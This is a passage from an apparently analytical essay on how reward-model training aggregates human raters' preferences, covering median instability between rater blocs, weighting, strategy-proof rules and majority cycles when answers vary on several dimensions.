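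Group preference matching avoids this problem because every valid division gives the same result. But the developer still chooses which answers raters can name as their favourite. If Pool B's raters see only the answers at 2 and 8, matching never produces the answer at 5. If they see only the answers at 5 and 8, the 52 raters at 2 have to name 5, and the model gives that answer 52% of the time.

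## What happens to the median when raters split into two blocs

The case against the majority target often starts from a pool like Pool B, with 52 raters at 2 and 48 at 8. Such a pool has a Condorcet winner. Suppose everyone in the larger bloc ranks the answers the same way. Between any two answers, the one this bloc prefers gets more than half the votes, whatever the other bloc thinks. The majority's ranking is therefore the same as the larger bloc's, so it can't contain a cycle, and that bloc's favourite beats every other answer.

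The argument doesn't depend on a single scale, so it also covers answers that differ in many ways at once. It does require exactly two blocs, because three can produce a cycle, as in the three-rater example. The larger bloc must also be uniform. Suppose 55 raters are spread evenly over 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other 45 are all at 8. The larger bloc's median is 2, but the median of all 100 raters is 4, the edge of that bloc nearest to the minority.

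A tight minority, one whose members rank things similarly, can even win when opinions don't fit on one scale. In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) simulated two clusters of voters, of 55% and 45%, with opposite central rankings. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments, chose the larger cluster's central ranking when the clusters were equally tight, but the smaller cluster's when that cluster was much tighter.

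### How few raters can move the median

Pool B's Condorcet winner depends on only a handful of people. Here is what happens as raters move from 2 to 8, one at a time.

| Raters at 2 | Raters at 8 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48 | 2 | 4.88 |
| 51 | 49 | 2 | 4.94 |
| 50 | 50 | Anything from 2 to 8 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 51 | 8 | 5.06 |
| 48 | 52 | 8 | 5.12 |

Moving four raters takes the median from 2 to 8 and the mean only from 4.88 to 5.12. Three would have been enough to move the median, and with an odd number of raters, one can be enough. *Lecture 13* (Zhao, 2021), a set of notes on privacy, considers data in which just over half the entries are 0 and the rest are at the top of the range. If 51 raters are at 0 and 50 are at 10, one rater switching from 0 to 10 moves the median from 0 to 10 and the mean by about 0.1.

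Statisticians recommend the median because it is stable against extreme values. If all 48 cautious raters in Pool B moved from 8 to 10, the median would stay at 2 and the mean would rise by almost a full point. But if the cautious raters became a majority, the median would move into their range of scores.

Gradual changes of opinion are harmless too. If no rater's ideal point moves by more than 0.1, neither does the median. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2018) calls an election unstable if an arbitrarily small change in one person's opinion can cause a large change in the result. The median is stable by that definition, but it jumps when raters cross the gap between the blocs, or when raters join or leave and change the blocs' sizes.

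Developers should expect the second kind of change. They hire a panel of raters from a larger population, contractors leave and are replaced, and the next model may be trained with a different panel. Even if nobody in the population changes their mind, the blocs' shares will vary from panel to panel.

### Why a thin centre makes the median unstable

For a large random panel, a standard formula describes how much the median varies:

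variance of the panel's median ≈ 1 / (4 · n · f(m)²)

Here n is the number of raters on the panel, m is the median of the population they come from, and f(m) is the density of opinion at m, meaning the share of the population per point of the scale near m. *Pointwise adaptive estimation for robust and quantile regression* (2009) cites the formula as a well-known result.

It takes two steps to see where the formula comes from:

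1. Half the population lies below m, but the share of a random panel below m varies, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 400 raters this is 2.5 percentage points.
2. To make up for an error in that share, the panel's median has to move until it has passed the same share of raters. If each point of the scale holds a share f(m), this takes a distance of 1/(2√n · f(m)). Squaring it gives the variance.

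Suppose 40% of the population is spread evenly between 4 and 6, with half of the rest on each side. Then the density at the median, f(m), is 0.2, and the median of a 400-rater panel has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points. If only 10% of the population is between 4 and 6, f(m) is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With a quarter as many people in the centre, the developer needs 16 times as many raters for the same precision.

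Each rater also has more influence when the centre is thin. *Robust location estimation with missing data* (2010) gives the influence of one observation on the median as plus or minus 1/(2f(m)), depending only on which side of the median the observation lies. Dividing by the number of raters gives the approximate effect of one extra rater. For a panel of 400, that effect is 0.006 points with the full centre and 0.025 with the thin one.

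The formula doesn't hold if the density falls to zero at the median, m. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2024) describe such cases in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*. The panel's median still approaches the population's, but more slowly. For example, if the density near m grows with the square of the distance from m, halving the typical error takes 64 times as many raters instead of four times as many.

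If there is a gap in the ratings with exactly half the population on each side, every point in the gap is a median, and more data cannot narrow that range. With equal blocs at 2 and 8, Paul and Kuchibhotla's 95% confidence interval would be at least six points wide at least 90% of the time, however large the panel.

Two blocs don't always leave a gap near the median, though. Campbell and Ackland (2026), in *A computational model of spatial politics*, simulated parties seeking votes from an electorate that formed two clusters across two issues but had a single peak of opinion on each issue. When there were two parties, both settled in the centre, but when there were four, they moved to the clusters. Similarly, a developer could find two blocs among the raters and still have many of them near the median on the scale that matters.

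The panel's median varies more when the blocs are further apart. Suppose the blocs are equal in size and opinions within each follow a bell curve. If their centres are 1.8 standard deviations apart, the density at the median is two thirds of what it would be if the blocs coincided, so the panel's median varies 1.5 times as much. If the centres are six standard deviations apart, the density is 90 times lower than if the blocs coincided, and the formula is no use for a panel of ordinary size.

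### How often a panel picks the smaller bloc

In Pool B everyone is at exactly 2 or 8, so there is no density to put into the formula. But the calculation is simpler, because a panel's median can only be one of those two points if the panel has an odd number of raters. Jentsch and Leucht (2015), in *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data*, work through the same problem with coin flips. If the smaller bloc has a share s of the population, the chance that it has a majority on a random panel of n raters is

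the sum of C(n, k) · s^k · (1 − s)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of panel members from the smaller bloc and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. The table shows how often the panel's median is the smaller bloc's position.

| Panel size | 52–48 population | 55–45 population | 60–40 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 41% | 32% |
| 25 | 42% | 31% | 15% |
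| 101 | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

When the population splits 52–48, the median of a 25-person panel is not much more likely than a coin toss to match the larger bloc's position. A panel of 41, about the size of the InstructGPT team, would pick the smaller bloc's position 40% of the time if its members were drawn at random, and a panel of 1,001 would still do so 10% of the time. The mean varies much less from panel to panel. With 25 members, its standard deviation is 0.6 points, against almost 3 for the median.

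Pool A's median of 5 is a compromise, but small panels often miss it because only 10% of the raters are at 5. A panel of 25 has its median at 5 only if neither bloc has 13 or more members, which happens 39% of the time. The other 61% of panels are divided equally between medians of 2 and 8. So three developers who all aim for the median, and each hire 25 raters from this population, could train a permissive model, a moderate one and a very cautious one. The chance of a median at 5 rises to 69% with 101 raters and 99.9% with 1,001.

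Jentsch and Leucht show that when the population is split exactly 50–50, the median is equally likely to fall in either bloc at every odd panel size, so a larger panel doesn't help. They also show that bootstrapping, a common way to check a result, can fail. A developer who bootstraps draws many new panels at random from the existing one, with replacement, and sees how often the median changes. For a large panel from an evenly split population, the share of redrawn panels with a median of 2 is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. About one time in ten, at least 95% of them would agree on the same bloc, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the median was stable. Jentsch and Leucht prove that drawing much smaller panels from the original one fixes this, so that the share settles near 50%, as it should.

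They also recommend a different statistic for data like these, the mid-quantile, which counts half the raters at each position as below it and then draws straight lines between the positions. For Pool B, this puts 26% of the raters below 2 and 76% below 8, so the 50% mark falls at 4.88. This equals the mean, as it always does when there are only two positions. Smoothing the median this way makes it stable but gives up the majority target.

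### Interpolating between the blocs

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a reward model should always follow the majority because of the jump at 50%. They suggest that in many applications a developer may prefer to interpolate between the two blocs, and they cite Lederer and colleagues for a rule that does this with rankings.

That rule, Squared Kemeny, is a small change to the Kemeny rule. Both use the swap distance between two rankings, which is the number of pairs of answers that the rankings put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest average swap distance to the raters' rankings. Squared Kemeny squares each distance before averaging.

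Suppose two blocs disagree on d pairs and the first has a share w of the raters. If a compromise ranking matches the first bloc on k of those pairs and the second on the other d − k, it is d − k swaps from the first bloc's ranking and k swaps from the second's.

- Kemeny minimises w · (d − k) + (1 − w) · k. This is a straight line in k, so the best choice is at one end, and the larger bloc wins every pair.
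- Squared Kemeny minimises w · (d − k)² + (1 − w) · k². This is lowest at k = w · d, rounded to a whole number, so each bloc wins pairs in proportion to its size.

Lederer and colleagues illustrate this with six hotels, ranked once by price and once by guests' reviews. The two rankings disagree on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, Squared Kemeny follows the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the reviews on three, while the Kemeny rule returns the price ranking. Lederer and colleagues also prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the weights, treats all options alike, responds continuously to changes in weight, and still chooses a ranking after merging two groups that each chose it.

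For Pool B, the result is stable but not very informative. Suppose the possible answers are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. One bloc ranks them in that order and the other in reverse, so they disagree on all six pairs. With a 52% share, the larger bloc is entitled to 3.12 pairs, which rounds to 3. If four raters switch sides, its share falls to 48% and its entitlement to 2.88 pairs, which also rounds to 3.

But six rankings give each bloc three pairs, and they all tie. Each of the four answers, including 2 and 8, comes first in at least one ranking, so sharing out the pairs fairly doesn't guarantee that a compromise comes first. The top answer matters most when a developer trains a model to produce high-scoring answers. The developer would need another rule to break the tie, such as choosing the answer nearest the mean.

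Squared Kemeny also has practical obstacles. It needs each rater's whole ranking, because two pools of raters can have the same vote shares on every pair and still get different results. Raters can gain by misreporting their rankings. Finding the best ranking is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although Lederer and colleagues could usually compute it for up to 80 options. They didn't design the rule for reward models or test it on one.

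### Why a jump may be acceptable

Supporters of the majority target can reply that a jump at 50% follows from counting votes equally. Under May's theorem, a fair rule for two options has to respond when voters change sides, so one more vote has to break a tie. If a rule gave the same result at 49% and 51%, the 2% who changed their minds would have no effect. Lederer and colleagues accept that majority behaviour is desirable in elections and when the aim is to discover a correct ranking from noisy judgments. They object to it in settings such as hotel searches, where a user who puts 60% of the weight on price doesn't want the other 40% ignored.

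Interpolation also works only if some answer between the blocs is acceptable. In Pool B the mean is 4.88, and no rater is within 2.8 points of it. If preferences are single-peaked, each bloc prefers an answer there to the other bloc's favourite. But a half-measure can be worse than either extreme. If one bloc wants the exact dose and the other wants a referral to a doctor, a vague dose with a vague warning might please neither. When the only possible answers are the two extremes, a developer who wants to avoid a jump has to mix them at random, which has the drawbacks of any lottery.

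A further defence is that the median jumps when the choice between the blocs makes the least difference overall. In Pool B, the raters' total distance from the answer is 288 at 2 and 312 at 8, so a panel that mistakenly picks 8 increases the total by only 8%. With an 80–20 split, the same mistake would quadruple the total but is very unlikely. This is a good defence if the developer cares about the total. It is weaker for the 52 raters who get an answer six points from their own, or for users whose model changes character between versions because the developer hired new raters. The losing bloc, which could already complain about being a permanent minority, can also complain that the outcome is unpredictable.

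Averaging isn't always smooth either. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam study elections in which people are less likely to vote if both candidates are far from their own views. They represent this with a utility that flattens out at long distances:

u = e^(−distance² / (2a²))

Beyond the distance a, each further step away matters less than the last. The election result in their model is the position with the highest total utility. With two blocs of equal size, this is the midpoint if the blocs are close together. Once they are far enough apart, there are two possible results, one near each bloc, and a tiny change in the blocs' sizes decides between them. The threshold is

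Δ² / (a² + σ²) = 1

where Δ is half the distance between the blocs' centres and σ is the standard deviation of opinion within each bloc.

In Pool B, Δ is 3 and σ is 0, so the threshold is at a = 3. If a is 4, the best answer is at about 4.7, and it moves to 5.3 when four raters switch sides. If a is 2, the same switch moves it from about 2.1 to 7.9, almost as far as the median moves. Raters might have utilities like this if an answer four points off is already useless to them and one six points off is hardly worse. The median jumps for a different reason, since it does so even when every rater votes and cares about every step. Still, maximising average satisfaction avoids large jumps if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, but may not if dissatisfaction levels off, so a developer can't assume that it will.

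### When the median is stable

Before training, a developer can check whether the median is stable by asking a random sample of raters for their ideal points, or for enough comparisons to estimate them. If many raters are near the centre, the median varies little from panel to panel. A panel drawn from a pool like Pool A, with 10% in the centre and equal blocs on either side, needs about 380 raters for a 95% chance that its median falls in the central group. If the centre held 30%, about 40 raters would be enough.

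Without a centre, stability depends on the margin between the blocs. If the larger bloc leads by a margin d, written as a fraction, the panel size that gives a 95% chance of picking its position is roughly

n ≈ 2.7 / d²

The panel needs about 70 raters for a 60–40 split, 270 for 55–45, 1,700 for 52–48 and 27,000 for 50.5–49.5. These figures assume that the raters are a random sample, judge independently and count equally. If opinion could shift by a point or two before the next model is trained, a larger panel won't make a 52–48 result last, because the population's median may have changed sides by then.

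## How weights and strategic answers move the median

In Pool B, 52 raters want an answer at 2 on the caution scale and 48 want one at 8. If the developer counts each of the 48 as 1.09 raters, they add up to 52.3 and the median moves from 2 to 8. A weighting difference that small can enter a training run unintentionally, for example because some raters work faster than others. Raters can also try to move the median by giving answers that don't match what they want.

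### Majorities by weight

Let W be the raters' total weight. A position m is a weighted median if the raters below it hold at most W/2 and so do the raters above it. Black's argument for the median still works if a majority means more than half of the weight. Whichever side of m a rival answer is on, the raters who prefer m hold at least half the weight. So no answer beats m, and if neither side holds exactly half, m is the Condorcet winner.

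A bloc's weight is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three blocs hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the weight. Any two of them make a majority, so the smallest bloc can help form one just as well as either large bloc. A bloc with 51% decides every vote alone, so the others have no influence. The table shows the weighted median for three positions of the 2% bloc, with the 49% blocs at 2 and 8.

| Weight at 2 | Weight at 8 | Smallest bloc at 0 | Smallest bloc at 5 | Smallest bloc at 10 |
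|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 51% | 47% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Raters with 2% of the weight can move the answer across the whole gap in the first row but can't move it at all in the second.

Weights come from at least three places:

- **Volume of work.** If every label counts once in the loss, a rater who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the weight of one who labels 100.
- **Demographic reweighting.** A developer whose pool doesn't match the population can multiply each group's weight by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool.
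- **Accuracy or consistency scores.** *Aggregation* suggests weighting judgments by their estimated quality, to reduce the effect of tired or distracted raters. Dropping a rater is the extreme case, a weight of zero.

### Why unequal weights add noise

Survey statisticians summarise the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

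With equal weights, this is just the number of raters. Otherwise it is smaller, because the result depends more on a few people and on the luck of who they are. If the weights have nothing to do with opinions, the share of the weight below the population's median varies from panel to panel with a variance of 1/(4 · n_eff). The earlier formula for the noise in a panel's median then holds with n_eff in place of n. Here are some pools of 100 raters:

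| Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| All equal | 100 |
| 20 raters weighted up to represent half the population | 64 |
| 10 raters label ten times as many pairs as the other 90 | 33 |
| One rater holds half of the total weight | 4 |

When a population splits 52–48, a panel needs about 1,700 equally weighted raters for a 95% chance of picking the larger bloc's position. If a tenth of the raters each do ten times as much labelling as each of the others, and are weighted accordingly, the panel needs about 5,100.

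Demographic weights can be worth the added noise. In the second row, a group that makes up half the population supplies only a fifth of the raters, so without reweighting the median would mostly reflect the other half. The formula also overstates the noise when the groups disagree with each other, because reweighting fixes each group's share instead of leaving it to chance. In the extreme case where everyone in one group is at 2 and everyone in the other is at 8, sampling noise disappears and the median depends entirely on which group the developer believes is larger.

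### Choosing the pool

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts from a pool in which a language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts. This suggests that demographic reweighting would usually move these ratings only a little, though a small shift can change the verdict on a borderline prompt.

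Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used the same ratings to study selection by consistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

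They then split the raters at the median inconsistency and simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt. They called the prompt harmful if a majority of the panel scored it above 50, which with five raters means the median score is above 50.

Panels of consistent raters gave a different majority label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 (7.3%). The paper's abstract gives 18.6% as the share of labels flipped by filtering out inconsistent raters, but that figure matches the sum of these two percentages. The consistent half also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the inconsistent half, so keeping only that half would raise the pool's average by about 6.6 points.

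These flips are weaker evidence than they look, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels change when the raters are split at random. With five raters and borderline prompts, some would. Their ratio also measures something narrower than reliability. A rater who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a dangerous one can look less consistent than a rater who gives both 70. Selecting for a low ratio may therefore favour people who judge by topic over people who judge by severity.

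The same paper has better evidence that some ratings are unreliable. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, which tests reliability directly. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters produces better reward models. A developer who does either is also choosing which raters' median to use. In this dataset, filtering or reweighting favours stricter judgments, and balancing the pool by demographics wouldn't correct that, because demographic traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

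### Which rules reward honesty

Ordinary reward-model training uses Borda scores, which can give raters a reason to answer dishonestly. In the earlier five-rater example, honest answers give B 7 points and A 6. If the three raters who rank A > B > C claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 4 and A wins.

Averaging ideal points also rewards exaggeration. If Pool B's 48 cautious raters all claim an ideal point of 10, the mean rises from 4.88 to 5.84. The other 52 can respond by claiming 0, which lowers the mean to 4.8.

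The median removes this temptation. A rater at 8 who claims 10 is still above the median of 2, so the median stays the same. That rater can move the median only by claiming a position below it, which can only push it further from 8.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out every rule with this property, for raters with single-peaked preferences on one scale. A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can ever get a better result by misreporting. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) gives the theorem for rules that treat all raters alike. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if its result can be written as

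median( p₁, …, pₙ, γ₁, …, γₙ₊₁ )

where p₁ to pₙ are the ideal points that the n raters report and γ₁ to γₙ₊₁ are numbers that the developer fixes beforehand. Economists call these fixed numbers phantom voters. If the rule must also never choose an answer that every rater likes less than some other one, n − 1 phantoms are enough, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains.

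The developer can get very different results by placing the phantoms differently. For Pool B, with 100 raters and 99 phantoms:

| Phantoms | Result | Result after four raters move from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 at 0 and 49 at 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 9.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| All at 10 | 8 | 8 |

The first row always gives the lowest ideal point and the last row the highest. The second row is the ordinary median, which jumps from one bloc to the other. Under the third row's rule, raters have just as much reason to answer honestly, but the result moves smoothly between the blocs. That result, 4.8, is also the mean when both blocs exaggerate as much as they can. So wanting honest answers isn't by itself a reason to choose the Condorcet winner, and a developer who dislikes the jump can avoid it without giving raters an incentive to lie.

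*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* adds that, on a single scale, every strategy-proof rule also resists manipulation by groups, so the 48 cautious raters in Pool B can't all gain by agreeing to answer dishonestly.

Weights don't change this as long as they are fixed. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) connect Moulin's phantoms to Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti's description of winning coalitions, the groups of raters who can together settle the outcome. Under a weighted median, these are the groups with more than half the weight. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) extends Moulin's medians to experts who have different weights and report probabilities. But if weight depends on the number of labels, raters can increase theirs by labelling more. The 48 could win Pool B by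 each labelling 10% more pairs than the others, while answering honestly every time.

The scale must be fixed too. If the developer works out the scale from the raters' answers, a rater might gain by changing the order of the answers along it.

A third condition matters more for reward models, because Moulin's theorem is about reported ideal points and developers usually collect comparisons. Suppose the ten raters in the middle of Pool A slightly prefer the answer at 8 to the one at 2. If everyone is honest, the answer at 5 beats both by 55 to 45. Now the 45 raters at 8 falsely claim to prefer 2 to 5:

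- 2 beats 5 by 90 to 10.
- 5 beats 8 by 55 to 45.
- 8 beats 2 by 55 to 45.

The lie creates a majority cycle. If the developer settles cycles with a maximal lottery, the model gives the answer at 8 with 80% probability and each of the other two with 10%. The liars' average distance from the answer falls from 3 points to 0.9. A developer could detect the lie, because no rater with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle answer last. But the developer would need to keep each rater's comparisons together, which anonymous labels don't allow.

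### Strategic raters in RLHF

Answers usually differ in more than one respect, and Moulin's theorem doesn't cover that case. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies it for k raters who each judge n pairs of answers. Every answer has d numerical features, and a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between raters. Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater chooses as if they had different weights.

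Their first example has two answers, a with features (½, ½) and b with features (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. A method that maximises total reward chooses a, which totals 1 against ¾ for b. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, so b wins and rater 1's true reward rises from ½ to ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

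A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose there are ten raters, and the method caps the total strength of each rater's feature weights at 1. Nine raters care only about the first feature, each with a weight of one ninth. Answer a has almost a full unit of that feature. Answer b has none of it, but has slightly more of a third feature, which no rater cares about, than a has of the first. It also has a trace of a second feature that only the tenth rater likes. If the tenth rater claims a weight of 1 on the third feature, b narrowly beats a, even though b is nearly worthless to everyone.

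This is a worst case, and it depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. If each of the nine had a weight of 1, the liar would lose by about nine to one. The proof also concerns a method that estimates each rater's reward separately and adds up the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't analyse ordinary training on pooled labels.

Without further assumptions, no fully strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If there are at least three possible answers and raters can have any preferences, a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance must either always pick one particular rater's favorite answer or always choose between the same two answers. A strategy-proof rule that uses chance can only choose at random among rules of these kinds.

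Random dictatorship, which picks a randomly drawn rater's favourite answer, shows where the factor of k comes from. Suppose 40 raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. Random dictatorship then picks an answer with a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice has a total of almost 40.

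### A median of reward models

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do and settle for approximate strategy-proofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has these steps:

1. Take each rater's comparisons separately.
2. Find the feature weights that make that rater's choices most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), and it amounts to fitting a small Bradley–Terry reward model for one person.
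3. Draw a confidence set around the estimate, containing all the weights that are still plausible given the data. More comparisons make it smaller.
4. Pick one plausible set of weights for every rater and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and collect all the resulting medians.
5. Score each policy the model could adopt by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part, which guards against errors in the estimates.
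6. Return the policy with the highest score.

The restriction is that the feature levels a policy can reach, averaged over prompts, form a box, so the model can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then has as much of a feature as possible if the median weight on it is positive, and as little as possible if the median weight is negative. Only the sign matters, so with perfect estimates a separate majority vote decides between more and less of each feature. A rater who wants more of a feature therefore gains nothing by claiming to want less.

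The restriction is a strong one for language models. An answer can't be as detailed as possible and also as brief as possible. Suppose three raters put these weights on the two qualities:

| | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

If more detail means equally less brevity, the model favors brevity, which has the higher median weight. Rater 1 prefers detail and can get it by claiming a weight of 0 on brevity, which lowers the median for brevity to 1. *Aggregation* raises a related problem with judging criteria separately: a very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

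Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategy-proof. The algorithm sees a limited number of comparisons, so it can get the sign of a rater's weight wrong, and the rater may gain by exaggerating to prevent that. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most

constant · κᵢ · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

where κᵢ is smaller when rater i's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies better. The Habermas Machine experiment described earlier used 768 features. With that many, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 only after 76,800 comparisons per rater, before taking the constant and κᵢ into account.

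Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best average reward as raters and comparisons increase. One term in their bound grows with the number of raters, so doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each. A bigger problem is that their proof uses a lemma that is true for symmetric pools but false in general, namely that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the pool grows. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of +1 on a feature and 40% put −4 on it. The median is +1 and the mean is −1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm maximises a feature that it should minimise.

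### When raters want their own answer to count

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a median makes raters dishonest. In each of many training rounds in their model, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another. Under the median scheme, the developer adopts the middle report. Hao and Duan prove that in equilibrium all the raters report the same number, which could be anything and need not match any rater's belief.

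Moulin's result assumes that raters want the outcome to be close to their ideal point and don't care whose report produced it, while Hao and Duan's assumes that raters want the developer to select their own report. Suppose three raters believe 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Under Moulin's assumption, the rater at 0.9 can't do better than report 0.9. Under Hao and Duan's, that rater has no chance of being selected with an honest report and gains by reporting 0.5 instead, even though the outcome stays at 0.5.

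The right assumption about raters depends partly on how the developer treats them. A volunteer who cares how a model talks about medicine resembles the rater Moulin assumes, but a contractor who can lose the job for disagreeing with colleagues has a reason to guess their answers. A developer that scores raters by their agreement with the panel's median can therefore remove the incentive the median gives them to answer honestly.

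Hao and Duan's own solution is to weight raters by accuracy. After each round, the developer observes which answers customers actually preferred and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight · (1 − α · average squared error)

The error is the gap between the rater's report and the result, where the result is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they didn't. α sets how fast the weights change. Squared error rewards honest reports. A rater who believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that, over many rounds, the weighted average of the reports does nearly as well as the most accurate rater. In their simulations, which use artificial raters, more accurate raters get more weight, as intended, while plain averaging and the median don't improve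 with time.

The scheme scores each rater's own preference as a forecast of what customers will prefer, which requires a result to compare it with. On questions of values, it therefore shifts weight toward raters who predict customers well, regardless of what the other raters want. It also makes the weights less equal. With five raters and the recommended α, after 100 rounds a rater with an average squared error of 0.20 has about 1.8 times the weight of one with 0.25.

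## Why a median rarely exists when preferences have several dimensions

Black's theorem requires every answer to lie on one scale, but answers about a medicine can differ in both caution and detail. Suppose we write each answer as (caution, detail), measured in points relative to the current model's answer at (0, 0). Rater 1's ideal point is the current answer. Rater 2 wants more caution, with an ideal point of (4, 0), and rater 3 wants more detail, with an ideal point of (0, 4). Each rater prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance.

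The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each feature separately, is an obvious candidate for the target. The raters' ideal levels of caution are 0, 4 and 0, and their ideal levels of detail are 0, 0 and 4, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). The table shows how far three answers are from each rater's ideal point.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
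| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4.12 |

- (1, 1) beats (0, 0) with the votes of raters 2 and 3.
- (1, 0) beats (1, 1) with the votes of raters 1 and 2.
- (0, 0) beats (1, 0) with the votes of raters 1 and 3.

This is a majority cycle, even though each rater has one ideal point and prefers answers closer to it. Every other answer in the plane also loses to some alternative, so there is no Condorcet winner.

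### When one answer can survive every vote

On any straight line through an answer x, each rater's favourite answer is the one nearest their ideal point, and they like other answers less the further those are from that favourite. Preferences along the line are therefore single-peaked, so x loses no vote there only if it is a median of the raters' favourites on that line. To lose no vote in the plane, x must be such a median on every line through it.

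Davis, DeGroot and Hinich (1972) showed that an answer is unbeaten if and only if every line through it has no more than half of the raters' ideal points on either side. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, state the condition in terms of such lines, called median lines. With an odd number of raters, an answer is unbeaten only if all the median lines pass through it. In the example, each side of the triangle formed by the three ideal points is a median line, since two of the points are on it and the third is to one side. No point lies on all three sides, so no answer is unbeaten.

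Charles Plott published a related condition in 1967 for raters with smooth preferences of any shape. If the number of raters is odd and exactly one of them has the answer as an ideal point, the condition requires the others to form pairs who want to move the answer in exactly opposite directions. When raters judge by distance, the ideal points of each pair lie on a straight line through the answer, on opposite sides of it but not necessarily equally far away.

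This symmetry is easy to break. Suppose five raters have ideal points at (0, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −5). The last four form two pairs on opposite sides of (0, 0), so (0, 0) beats every other answer. If the rater at (0, 2) moves to (0.1, 2), they are no longer directly opposite the rater at (0, −5). The answer at (0.05, −0.001) now beats (0, 0) by three votes to two, and no other answer becomes a Condorcet winner.

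McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to populations with a continuous spread of opinion. The extended condition requires that, for every cone of directions leading away from the answer, as many people want to move the answer into that cone as into the opposite one. A bell curve in several dimensions meets this condition, and *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) notes that such symmetry rules out cycles. But a random panel from that population will almost never be exactly symmetric. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, concluded that even modest differences in taste violate the conditions economists had proposed for avoiding cycles.

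One exception is a pool in which more than half of the raters share an ideal point, as in Pool B. That point is the Condorcet winner in any number of dimensions. If the triangle's corners represent three equal blocs instead of three people, no bloc has a majority.

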